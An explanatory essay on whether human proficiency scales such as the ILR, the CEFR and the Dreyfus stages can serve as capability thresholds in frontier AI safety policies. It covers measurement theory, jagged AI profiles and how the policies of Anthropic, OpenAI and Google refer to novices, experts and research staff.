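# Human proficiency scales and AI capability thresholds

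## What a proficiency level and a capability threshold each claim

A proficiency scale is an ordered set of levels, each with a description of what a person at that level can do. The US government grades language skill from 0 to 5 on the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) scale, with "plus" levels in between. The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) has six main levels, from A1 to C2. Many trades and professions use human tiers, which are levels named by experience or training, such as novice, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Since 2023, AI developers have included similar tiers in the capability thresholds in their safety rules. A capability threshold is a described capability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it.

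The Interagency Language Roundtable's *Language Skill Level Descriptions* calls level 3 in speaking General Professional Proficiency. A speaker at this level can "participate effectively in most formal and informal conversations" on practical, social and professional topics, which includes running a meeting, delivering a briefing and answering objections. The accent may be obviously foreign, and the speaker makes mistakes in rare or complicated constructions, but these mistakes almost never interfere with understanding.

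The threshold comes from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety rules of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers AI systems that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For models with that ability, Anthropic plans to filter what the model will discuss, give exemptions to vetted users who need them, constantly try to break its own defences, and tighten security.

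Both passages use a kind of person to mark out an amount of ability, but the person has a different role in each. The ILR's professional is the one whom examiners grade. Anthropic's science graduate is the one whom the model helps, and the threshold leaves the model's own level open. (Another threshold in the same policy does compare the model with a person: it applies once a model can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists in weapons development.)

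The question is whether such levels keep their meaning when people apply them to AI systems. If an examiner gives a diplomat a 3, the diplomat's employer can guess a great deal about how the diplomat would handle conversations the examiner never tried. If a developer reports that a model performs like a graduate or an expert, it is much less clear what else we can conclude about the model. Most of the ideas for thinking about this come from measurement theory and predate AI safety by half a century or more.

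### What kind of number a level is

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members finished about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) argued that they were really disagreeing about what "measurement" means. He proposed to call any rule for assigning numerals to things a measurement, and then to ask which of four kinds of scale the rule produces.

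| Scale | Example | What the numbers tell you | What you can do to them without losing anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Football shirt numbers | Which player is which | Swap them freely |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Which is harder, but not by how much | Anything that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Centigrade | How large the differences are, from an arbitrary zero | Multiply by a positive constant and add another |
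| Ratio | Length | Differences and proportions, from a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant |

Stevens proposed that if a scale still serves its purpose after you square every value, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring the ILR levels turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Every speaker keeps the same description and place in the order, so the ILR scale is ordinal. Its data codes support this conclusion. Examiners record level 2 as 20 and level 2+ as 26, where the 6 means that a speaker is well past level 2 and short of level 3, not that they are six tenths of the way there.

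Because proficiency levels only rank speakers, their average depends on the numbers chosen to label them. Suppose one embassy has two speakers at levels 1 and 5, and another has two speakers at level 3. Both average 3. If we square the numbers, which keeps the levels in the same order, the averages become 13 and 9. For the same reason, a report that a model has "gone up one tier" doesn't show how much it improved, since the step from novice to apprentice may be far smaller than the step from practitioner to expert.

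Stevens conceded that psychologists constantly average ordinal scores and often learn something from it, and he asked for caution rather than a ban. Some statisticians reject his scheme itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson complained that its users ignored both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. That dispute is mostly about which statistics to allow, and it does not make the intervals between ordinal scores equal.

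### When one number is enough

Ordered levels have to measure more or less of some quantity. Testers call this quantity a latent variable. Nobody observes it directly, so they infer it from the pattern of answers, as a teacher infers reading ability from a pupil's answers about several passages. A set of results is unidimensional when differences in one such quantity explain it. This might well be true of results on addition, multiplication and long division, but it is almost certainly not true of results on spelling and sprinting.

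The cleanest case is easy to draw. Three people attempt three speaking tasks, which run from easy to hard.

| | Order a meal | Describe a past trip | Defend a policy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| Ben | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| Cara | pass | fail | fail | 1 |

In a Guttman pattern, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, anyone who passes a harder task also passes every easier one. Ben's score of 2 therefore tells you that he passed the two easiest tasks. Guttman described the pattern in 1944, in a passage that *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) reprints. He wrote that, for tasks with only two outcomes, the pattern is "necessary and sufficient" for a single variable to account for all the results.

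Now change one cell, and let Cara pass the hardest task.

| | Order a meal | Describe a past trip | Defend a policy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| Ben | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| Cara | pass | fail | **pass** | 2 |

Ben and Cara both score 2 but can do different tasks, so you can no longer tell from the score who can do what. Reordering the columns does not help, because if "defend a policy" moves to the middle, Cara fits the pattern but Ben no longer does.

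Testers put a number on the damage with the coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 minus the share of responses that count as errors. Douglas W. Coleman of the University of Toledo, whom *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* quotes, wants it to be at least 0.90. Treat the changed cell as one error among nine responses and the coefficient is 0.89. Count both of the answers that a score of 2 now mispredicts for Cara and it is 0.78. (Nine responses are far too few for a real verdict, of course.)

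Perfect Guttman patterns are rare even among people, who sometimes guess correctly or perform below their ability. So testers often use a probabilistic version, in which greater ability raises the chance of passing a task but doesn't guarantee it. In the Rasch model, the best-known of these, the chance of passing is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A person whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. The model still assigns one ability to each person and one difficulty to each task, so harder tasks are harder for everyone.

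A Guttman pattern is a finding about a particular population. People tend to learn to describe a trip before they learn to defend a policy, but logic doesn't require that order. The Roundtable says its statements on accuracy follow the typical stages by which students in formal training programmes learn the most commonly taught languages, and it warns that the details often differ for other languages. A language model doesn't learn through such a programme, so its abilities may not follow the same order.

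A system that learned in some other way may therefore have a jagged profile, doing well on some tasks but failing others that people find no harder. For example, a program might draft a persuasive editorial but muddle the times in a bus timetable. Cara, in the second table, has a slightly jagged profile. Test designers already look for individual questions that two groups of equally able people pass at different rates. Their method assumes that the two groups' abilities are comparable, which is disputed when the groups are people and machines.

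In *The Effect of Text Difficulty on Machine Translation Performance* (2004), the language testers Clifford, Granoien and colleagues examined whether texts that are harder for people are also harder for machine translation. They collected texts in five languages at seven ILR levels, from 1 to 4, ran machine translation on four of the languages, and scored the output automatically against human translations. The Spanish output tended to get worse as the ILR level rose, so the human order of difficulty carried over in that language. The Arabic, Russian and Korean output scored lower than correct words in scrambled order would have, and showed no clear relation to level. The pilot could not settle much because the collection was small and the translations were so poor, and today's systems use a different technology. But the researchers warned that what is difficult for people might be easy for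 machines, and the reverse. The human order therefore needs to be checked for each kind of system.

### Ranking, summarising and deciding

People use levels for three jobs, which need different things from the scale.

One is to rank performers, which requires only a count of the tasks each person passed. That count can sort anyone, including an awkward case like Cara.

Another is to summarise a set of abilities so that people can infer the untested ones. The ILR scale is openly meant to do this. The examples in its descriptions "illustrate, but do not exhaustively describe" what a speaker can do, and each main level implies control of the levels below it. Clifford and colleagues predict that a linguist at a given level should understand a document rated at that level and have increasing difficulty with documents above it. This prediction covers documents the linguist has never seen, and it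 holds only to the extent that the abilities occur together.

This habit also shapes self-assessment forms. DLNSEO's *ILR Self-Assessment Guides*, from the US defence department's language office, tell readers to start at level 1 and move up only after answering "yes" to every statement. A single "no" means that the reader is not at that level. Somebody who answered "no" to one statement at level 1 but could do everything at level 3 would be rated below level 1. This presumably does little harm with human learners, because such people are rare, but the result could be badly wrong for an AI system with uneven abilities.

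A scale can rank people or models well without showing what each of them can do. A decathlon points total, for example, ranks athletes well enough to award medals, but it does not show how high the winner can pole-vault, and the athlete in fifth place may vault higher. AI leaderboards can have the same weakness. A model that passes 80 of 100 tasks ranks above one that passes 70, but the lower-ranked model may be the only one of the two that passes the task you are worried about.

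The remaining job is to trigger a decision. For this, testers need a cut score, the score at which they judge that a test-taker has reached a level. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie, 2006) describes cut scores as points on a test's scale that people use to determine whether a score is sufficient for some purpose. A college might put students who score 60 or more into the advanced course and the rest into the basic one. A score can trigger a decision without summarising anything. For example, passing an eyesight test is a sensible condition for a driving licence, even though the test measures almost nothing else about a person's driving.

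Capability thresholds are designed to trigger action by the developer when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced two thresholds, High and Critical, which "map to specific operational commitments". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

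But these triggers usually depend on a summary too. No responsible developer will have volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so developers test related abilities and infer the rest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices and a public benchmark of biology questions. Judging from those results whether the model could help someone build a weapon requires an inference about untested abilities, and a jagged profile undermines that use of a level more than any other. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas an ILR level comes from an authorised examination.

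### The policies, and four views of the transfer

Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are their published rules for assessing and containing severe risks from their most capable models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. A typical policy also covers how the developer will test its models and protect them from theft, and when it will stop deployment or development.

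California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

These thresholds and level descriptions are recent and still changing. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 by July, rewording two of its thresholds in the process. A working group drafted new Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) descriptions from 2014 to 2021, and the Roundtable presents them as a proposal.

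There are roughly four views on whether human proficiency levels can serve as AI capability thresholds. Some people think they work well enough, because "expert" is a fair description of a model that does what an expert does, and everybody already understands the word. Others think the levels mislead, because a model can pass an expert's test without having the rest of an expert's abilities. A third group would keep levels but replace the single scale with several, each calibrated for one kind of ability. The last group would base thresholds on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and would worry less about the model's own level.

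## How the language scales were built and what supports them

Human levels can only carry over to AI systems if they mean something for humans. Language levels do, at least in part. Language testers have argued about them for about seventy years, and they have published their designs and numbers and acknowledged some shortcomings.

### The ILR scale and the sustained-performance rule

The ILR scale began in the mid-1950s at the Foreign Service Institute, where the US State Department trains its diplomats. The department needed to verify which languages its employees could speak. Clifford (2018), in *Test Validation for People with (Proficiency) Standards*, credits the solution to John B. Carroll, a Harvard professor whom the department consulted. Carroll suggested that examiners compare each speaker with a description of observable behaviour and decide "yes, can do" or "no, can't do". As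 in a driving test, the result would not depend on how other candidates performed. The institute tested speakers in a face-to-face interview, which the National Academies' *A Brief History of Foreign Language Assessment in the United States* describes as the dominant American approach.

The table condenses the speaking levels in DLNSEO's *Pre-2020 ILR Skill Level Descriptors for Speaking, Listening, Reading and Writing*, the wording examiners used before a recent revision.

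| Level | Name | What a speaker can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No proficiency | Produce an occasional isolated word |
| 1 | Elementary | Hold very simple conversations on familiar topics, with a patient listener |
| 2 | Limited working | Handle everyday social talk and routine matters at work |
| 3 | General professional | Take an effective part in most social and professional conversations |
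| 4 | Advanced professional | Speak fluently and accurately for nearly any professional need |
| 5 | Functionally native | Speak like a highly articulate, well-educated native speaker |

The scale has plus levels between its whole-number levels. At 2+, a typical speaker has precise grammar or a strong vocabulary, but not both. Examiners rate speaking, listening, reading and writing separately, so a diplomat might read at level 3 and speak at level 2.

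An interviewer places a speaker by finding a floor and a ceiling. In Peace Corps interviews of volunteers, "level checks" establish what the speaker can do consistently, and "probes" raise the difficulty until patterns of errors appear. An interviewer might ask the way to the station, then about last summer's holiday, and, if both go smoothly, whether the government should raise fuel taxes. If a speaker who had been fluent now gropes for words or retreats into short phrases, the interviewer has found the ceiling. Interviewers for ACTFL (1994), an association of American language teachers whose scale descends from the government's, often add a role-play to elicit language that rarely comes up in conversation. A second certified tester then rates the recording independently.

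Under the sustained-performance rule, a person receives a level only if these observations show that they meet it consistently and also meet every level below it. The Interagency Language Roundtable writes in its revised reading descriptions that a higher performance in one aspect does not justify a higher general rating, so an excellent vocabulary doesn't make up for weak grammar.

Test designers must decide how consistently someone has to perform at a level to be rated at it. The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center's *Defense Language Proficiency Testing System 5 Framework* (2009), which covers the US military's computer-based reading and listening tests, requires correct answers to 70% of a pool of questions that represents the level, on the reasoning that people at a level should manage considerably more than half of its material, but not all of it. A few experts agreed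 on the figure, partly from experience with very different tests, and a footnote acknowledges that it still needs a more formal justification.

Clifford shows what the rule does with an invented pair of learners, who each answer 20 questions at each of three levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 17 | 15 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Bob | 17 | 11 | 9 | 37 | 1+ |

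Bob answers more questions correctly but gets the lower rating, because 11 out of 20 is too few to count as sustained performance at level 2. Clifford compares the levels to buckets that fill to the top in order, although some water reaches the second and third before the first is full, because learners pick up some advanced skills early. The examiner looks at how full each bucket is.

By design, the rule does not count Bob's nine correct answers at level 3. This makes sense for an employer who needs someone to read routine correspondence reliably. It would mislead anyone who wants to know whether Bob could ever understand a particular level 3 document, since on these numbers he is more likely to than Alice.

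### How the CEFR got its order

The Council of Europe, which published the CEFR in 2001, divides methods of building a scale into intuitive, qualitative and quantitative. The ILR scale developed intuitively, as a core group worked with its levels inside an institution for years and gradually came to share an understanding of them.

In *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency* (1996), the British linguist Brian North observed that virtually all existing scales came from the intuition of one author or a small committee. He doubted that this method was good enough for a scale that whole countries would share. If an author puts a description at the wrong level, examiners trained to agree with each other will repeat the mistake.

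The CEFR relies on can-do descriptors, which are short, positive statements that make sense on their own. A listener at A1 can understand numbers, prices and times, one at B1 can follow many films in which the pictures and action convey most of the story, and one at C1 can keep up with a lively conversation between native speakers. In the 1990s, North and Günther Schneider worked out the order of such descriptors in a project in Swiss schools and adult education.

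The researchers began by splitting existing scales into single-sentence descriptors, which gave them a pool of about 1,000 in each of two years. In 32 workshops, teachers sorted the descriptors by topic and by level. The researchers discarded those that teachers found unclear or placed inconsistently and put the rest into questionnaires of 50 descriptors each, which teachers used to rate their own learners. A 0 meant the task was definitely beyond the learner, a 2 that the learner could do it without help in normal circumstances, and a 4 that the learner could clearly do better. The work involved 100 teachers of English in 1994 and 184 teachers of English, French and German in 1995.

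The researchers then had to separate three things that affect every rating: how able the learner is, how hard the task is, and how strict the teacher is. They used an extended form of the Rasch model. If we simplify the ratings to yes or no, the chance of a yes is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty − strictness)).

Suppose a learner's ability is 2 and a descriptor's difficulty is 0.5. A teacher of average strictness (0) says yes with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. For a teacher one unit stricter, the probability is 62%. The researchers estimated strictness by having teachers rate the same learners on video. They put all the questionnaires on one scale by repeating some descriptors, called anchors, in more than one questionnaire.

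The analysis places every descriptor and every learner on one line. North cut the line into ten levels at almost equal intervals, and the published framework has six main levels, some of which users can subdivide. The almost equal intervals give the CEFR a better claim to equal steps than the ILR scale has, but only in the model's units, where steps of equal size multiply the odds of success by the same factor. North admits that where to cut the line is still a matter of judgement.

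The descriptors' order of difficulty was stable from 1994 to 1995. North calculated the difficulty of 108 speaking and listening descriptors from the 1995 ratings alone, then again with 62 of the 70 anchors fixed at their 1994 values, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.992. This correlation overstates the stability somewhat, because both calculations use the 1995 ratings and North had already removed the other 8 anchors for drifting. But only 50 of the 184 teachers in 1995 taught English, so teachers of French and German evidently saw much the same order as the English teachers had the year before.

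Reading did not fit on the same scale as speaking and listening, so North scaled it separately. He removed descriptors of socio-cultural competence, which may have measured something other than language or been vague. He also removed descriptors of telephoning, formal meetings and presentations, which teachers had to guess about because they had never seen their learners do these things. Removing descriptors that do not fit is normal practice and makes the remaining scale more precise. But it also means that the final scale's good fit is weak evidence that language ability as a whole varies along a single dimension.

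The learners' own ratings agreed poorly with their teachers'. For the 208 learners whose ratings North could compare, the correlation was about 0.39, whereas other studies had typically found 0.5 to 0.7. North called the result provisional and pointed out that it doesn't show which group was right. Many teachers exaggerated the differences between pupils in the same class.

### Whether the levels form a hierarchy

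Test answers provide more direct evidence than teachers' opinions. *Empirical Validation of Reading Proficiency Guidelines* (Clifford and Cox, 2013) matched texts and reading tasks to the levels of the ACTFL scale and related scales, then analysed results from three separate language studies. It found significant differences in difficulty between the levels it tested. *Empirical Validation of Listening Proficiency Guidelines* (Cox and Clifford, 2014) applied the same design to listening.

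Clifford's 2018 presentation contains the kind of numbers that such a test should produce. They come from 680 people who took an English reading test with four sets of five questions at each of three levels of NATO's version of the ILR scale. The last column of the table is calculated from the Rasch model for a reader who answers 70% of level 2 questions correctly.

| Level | Difficulty of the four sets | Chance of a correct answer |
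|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 to −1.5 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 34% |

To get 70% on questions of difficulty 0.3, a reader needs an ability of 0.3 + ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.15. At level 3, the chance of success is then 1 / (1 + e^0.65), which is 34%. So this reader would comfortably pass level 1, just pass level 2 and clearly fail level 3, although a third of the level 3 answers would still be right. (The formula makes no allowance for lucky guesses.)

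The levels are clearly separated. Sets at the same level differ by at most 0.2 units, while the nearest sets at neighbouring levels are 1.5 apart. But the test's design helps to produce this separation. Clifford interprets only questions for which the author's purpose, the type of text and the reader's task all belong to the same level. This excludes, for example, a question that requires a subtle inference about a simple text. The result shows that testers can build distinct levels from carefully matched materials, but not that everything people read fits neatly into one of them.

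The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center reports that difficulty on the military's listening tests generally rises with ILR level, but that the two "are not perfectly correlated". Texts and tasks within a single level often vary a lot in difficulty for any one examinee.

The statistics and the scoring are also in tension. If answers fitted the Rasch model exactly, a person's total score would contain all the test's information about their ability, and Bob would be a slightly better reader than Alice. Scoring each level separately is useful only because real people depart from the model. The sustained-performance rule therefore serves partly to protect against cases where the hierarchy doesn't hold for an individual.

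### What the critics say

The Dutch linguist Jan Hulstijn objected in *The shaky ground beneath the CEFR* (2007) that the European scale is based on teachers' perceptions of learners and not on how learners develop. Swiss teachers may agree that arguing a case is harder than describing a holiday, but their agreement doesn't show that pupils learn the two in that order. To find that out, you would have to follow pupils as they learn. Even if they do learn in that order, the reason might just be that textbooks put holidays first.

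Other testers share the complaint. *The reification of the Common European Framework of Reference* repeats Glenn Fulcher's verdict that the scales are "essentially a-theoretical" and calls them "Frankenstein scales" because statistics, rather than a theory of language learning, determined which descriptors went into them. Apparently North and Schneider had already conceded in 1998 that the scales lacked such a theory.

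The critics are right about the data, but how much that matters depends on what the levels are used for. Teachers' shared sense of what is difficult works well for a school placing a new pupil in a suitable class, but it is not enough for an employer who assumes that every B2 speaker can do everything at B1. Clifford's reading results fill part of the gap, since they record 680 people's answers rather than opinions of their ability. But those people took the test only once. Comparing weaker readers with stronger ones shows which questions are harder, but not whether each reader progressed in the same way. There is therefore good evidence for the order of difficulty, but rather less that people learn in that order.

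Another worry is that people have uneven skills. Someone who grew up hearing Korean at home may chat easily but struggle to read a newspaper editorial. Separate ratings for speaking and reading capture much of this unevenness, and North's trouble with the reading descriptors suggests that they are necessary. They don't capture unevenness within a single skill, where an examiner has to combine grammar, vocabulary and cultural knowledge into one number. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reports concerns that the State Department's test was biased against native and heritage speakers. It also reports that the institute spent a year examining how it trains and tests heritage speakers.

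The top level of the scale, 5, has caused the most embarrassment. For decades it meant speaking like a well-educated native speaker, but native speakers differ widely in how well they speak, and it isn't obvious whose education should count. *The ILR Skill Level Descriptions for the 21st century* explains that the 2021 revision tried to remove measures that relied on membership of a social group. Level 5 now describes mastery without mentioning native speakers. The Defense Department accepted the new wording in May 2022, according to DLNSEO's *Interagency Language Roundtable Skill Level Descriptors for Department of Defense*.

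New wording doesn't make the top levels easier to measure. The Foreign Service Institute now reports 4, 4+ and 5 as a single category, partly because no job in the department requires more than a 4 and partly because examiners find these levels hard to tell apart. In Switzerland, North's questionnaire for very advanced learners didn't produce enough data to analyse. Few people reach the top, so testers have few performances to calibrate against. The highest human levels have the least evidence behind them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to borrow them.

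### Novices, experts and years of experience

*Mapping TOEIC Test Scores to the STANAG 6001 Language Proficiency Levels* (Tannenbaum and Baron, 2010) lists NATO's language levels above "no proficiency" as survival, functional, professional, expert and highly articulate native. "Expert" is level 4 and has a written description and an examination, whereas in most professions the word has neither.

The best-known account of professional tiers comes from the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an engineer and a philosopher at Berkeley, who first set it out in a 1980 report for the US Air Force. In the version that became popular, a learner passes through five stages:

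- A novice follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed.
- An advanced beginner also notices things that the rules leave out, such as the sound of the engine.
- A competent performer picks a goal, makes a plan and feels responsible for how it turns out.
- A proficient performer sees at once what matters, but still has to think about what to do.
- An expert sees what matters and usually acts without deliberating.

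The Dreyfuses developed their model by reflecting on how pilots, chess players, drivers and language learners experience their skills, which is an intuitive method in the Council of Europe's terms. They did not calibrate a set of tasks, and the model has no cut score separating competent from proficient. Many teachers and nurses still find it true to life.

The Dreyfus stages mainly describe how a person thinks, whereas the ILR scale and the CEFR describe what a person can do. Two mechanics might repair the same engine equally well, one by working through a checklist and the other by intuition, and the Dreyfus model would put them in different stages. Calling a performer an "expert" based only on results therefore leaves out most of what the model means by the word.

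Employers often use years of experience instead of a test because they are easy to check. But years are a poor substitute even in language learning, where the stages of progress are unusually well defined. In North's provisional results, average achievement in French rose with each year at the Gymnasium, the academic secondary school, but a substantial minority of pupils seemed to make little or no progress. The pattern was even clearer in German.

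A language level also can't substitute for a measure of professional skill. Clifford notes that language proficiency is usually necessary for a job but not sufficient, and leaves the other requirements to separate technical tests. A diplomat with General Professional Proficiency in Arabic won't fail at the job for lack of Arabic, but may fail for other reasons.

### Why levels tell us so much about people

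Levels work as well as they do partly because test-takers are alike and learn along similar paths. Beginners in any language meet the common words first because those words are everywhere, and courses reinforce that order. As a result, untested abilities tend to keep pace with tested ones. Hacking, Rubio and Tschirner, in *Vocabulary Size, Reading Proficiency and Curricular Design*, found very high correlations between reading level and vocabulary among 155 American college students of Chinese, Russian and Spanish, so a student's reading level was a good guide to how many words the student knew.

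People also share limits of memory and attention. The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center explains that less able readers and listeners use most of their mental capacity to decode words and grammar. More able ones do this automatically, which frees them to draw inferences and check their own understanding. The levels are therefore causally linked as well as ordered, because a person who struggles with the basics has too little capacity left for anything harder. The test conditions make these limits matter. On the multiple-choice test, for example, examinees can't take notes and hear listening passages at most twice.

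Each multiple-choice test in the military's system starts with at least 360 questions. Reviewers outside the writing team check the level of every passage, and the two sides discard any passage whose level they can't agree on. The writers then measure the questions' difficulty by trying them on a large group of people. Finished tests also contain some unscored questions for research. If a version is easier than the pool it came from, examinees have to get more than 70% right. A Council of Europe paper on setting standards treats this kind of maintenance as fundamental, since the meaning of a level can easily change from one year to the next.

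According to the Council of Europe, Rasch values stay constant for future groups provided that those groups belong to "the same statistical population". Even careful calibration may therefore not hold for a language model, though it presumably would for a new class of Swiss teenagers.

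## Where human tiers appear in frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies use terms for human skill, such as "novice" and "expert", without the examinations and trial groups that give language levels their meaning. Companies that write these terms into a threshold add a short definition at most. This does less damage than one might expect, because many of the terms don't grade the model.

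Version 3.4 of Anthropic's frontier safety policy took effect in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.

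Ten of the seventeen thresholds in the three policies mention a kind of person or team. This may be whoever the model helps, whoever it replaces, or whoever the task would normally need.

| Kind of person or team | Role | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a basic technical background | Helped | Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons |
| "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Helped | OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High |
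| Expert | Helped | OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical |
| Groups with low to medium resources | Helped | Google, both levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| World-leading specialist | Replaced, and normally needed | Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Mid-career research engineer | Replaced | OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High |
| Research scientist | Surpassed | OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical |
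| The company's whole research staff | Replaced | Anthropic, automated research |
| Any team working to improve AI | Replaced | Google, automated research |

### The person helped

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices real help in creating known threats. OpenAI counts as a novice anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so most of the public would not qualify. Anthropic doesn't say that the background has to be relevant, so a mathematics graduate would seem to fit its description but perhaps not OpenAI's. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and doesn't specify their skill, so the term could cover a lone biologist with little money or a modestly funded cult without a biologist.

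All three companies compare what people could do with the model to what they could do without it, and they fix the date of that baseline. OpenAI assumes unlimited access to the tools of 2021, Google assumes a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world where the best models are those of 2023. If developers instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could eventually enable a novice to make a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. But the fixed date also makes the novice somewhat hypothetical, since science graduates who have never worked with a chatbot are probably hard to find by now.

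When a threshold mentions an "expert", you can't tell how capable the model must be unless you know whether it is helping the expert or replacing them. For a fixed task, a model must be more capable to help a less skilled person. For example, it must contribute more to help an undergraduate do a job that usually requires a doctorate than to help a postdoctoral researcher do the same job. But replacing a postdoctoral researcher requires a more capable model than replacing an undergraduate.

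OpenAI's two biological thresholds differ in both the task and the person being helped. A model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most serious class. The terms "novice" and "expert" only rank people by skill, so nobody can say which kind of help covers the larger skill gap.

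OpenAI ranks the harm, saying that High capabilities significantly increase existing risks, whereas Critical ones create a "qualitatively new threat vector". It expects that a new agent of this kind could kill millions of people. Google's two levels for weapons differ only in harm, which rises from "significant" to "severe", while the people helped stay the same.

### The person replaced

Several thresholds for AI research compare the model with staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold concerns total effect, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A model might write code ten times as fast as the engineer, be very bad at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and still have the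 same impact. The ILR's sustained-performance rule does not allow strengths to offset weaknesses in this way.

Anthropic and Google set a condition much closer to the ILR's. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Google asks whether a model can fully automate the work of any of its teams focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Weaknesses count under both thresholds, because a research staff collectively does everything the research needs, and one serious gap in the model's abilities would leave work for people to do. The drawback is that a model with uneven abilities could do nearly all the research for years without being a full substitute.

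Anthropic's threshold could still cover such a model, since it also applies if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, and because yearly gains multiply, the result is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

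OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also has two alternatives. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which it calls a leading indicator. The other, a lagging indicator, is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold would probably be met, but OpenAI's lagging indicator would not. Google's threshold requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so it might be met before either.

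These measures of pace avoid arguments about what an engineer is but are hard to apply. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic once had a lower tier in this area, created in March 2025 when it split its research threshold in two. This tier covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached this level, and said the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add a threshold that is earlier or easier to measure.

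### The person the task would normally need

A developer can also refer to human performance simply to show how hard a task is. Anthropic's original policy specified an autonomy benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A tester can time an expert without having to define expertise in general. But a model that finishes a four-hour task has shown only that it can do that task, whereas an expert who finished it could probably also explain the result to a colleague or notice that the client had asked for the wrong thing. Tasks that take an expert longer also aren't necessarily harder for a model, as the early machine-translation results from Clifford, Granoien and colleagues suggest.

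Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a person in all three ways. A model reaches the threshold if it can help a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. The model helps the team and replaces the specialist, whose level of expertise also shows how difficult the work is.

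This wording is more exact than the corresponding March 2025 threshold, which concerned models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, because it specifies that the model must contribute the scarce expertise. A model that did not know how to run a laboratory or manage a budget could still cross the threshold, since the team can do those things itself. "World-leading specialist" therefore implies a much narrower range of abilities in a model than it would in a person.

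### Thresholds without a person

The other seven thresholds don't mention any kind of person. OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds describe the work a model can do and how little supervision it needs. A model is at High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses. It is at Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal. Applying these thresholds requires a judgment about what counts as "reasonably hardened", but not about who counts as an expert hacker.

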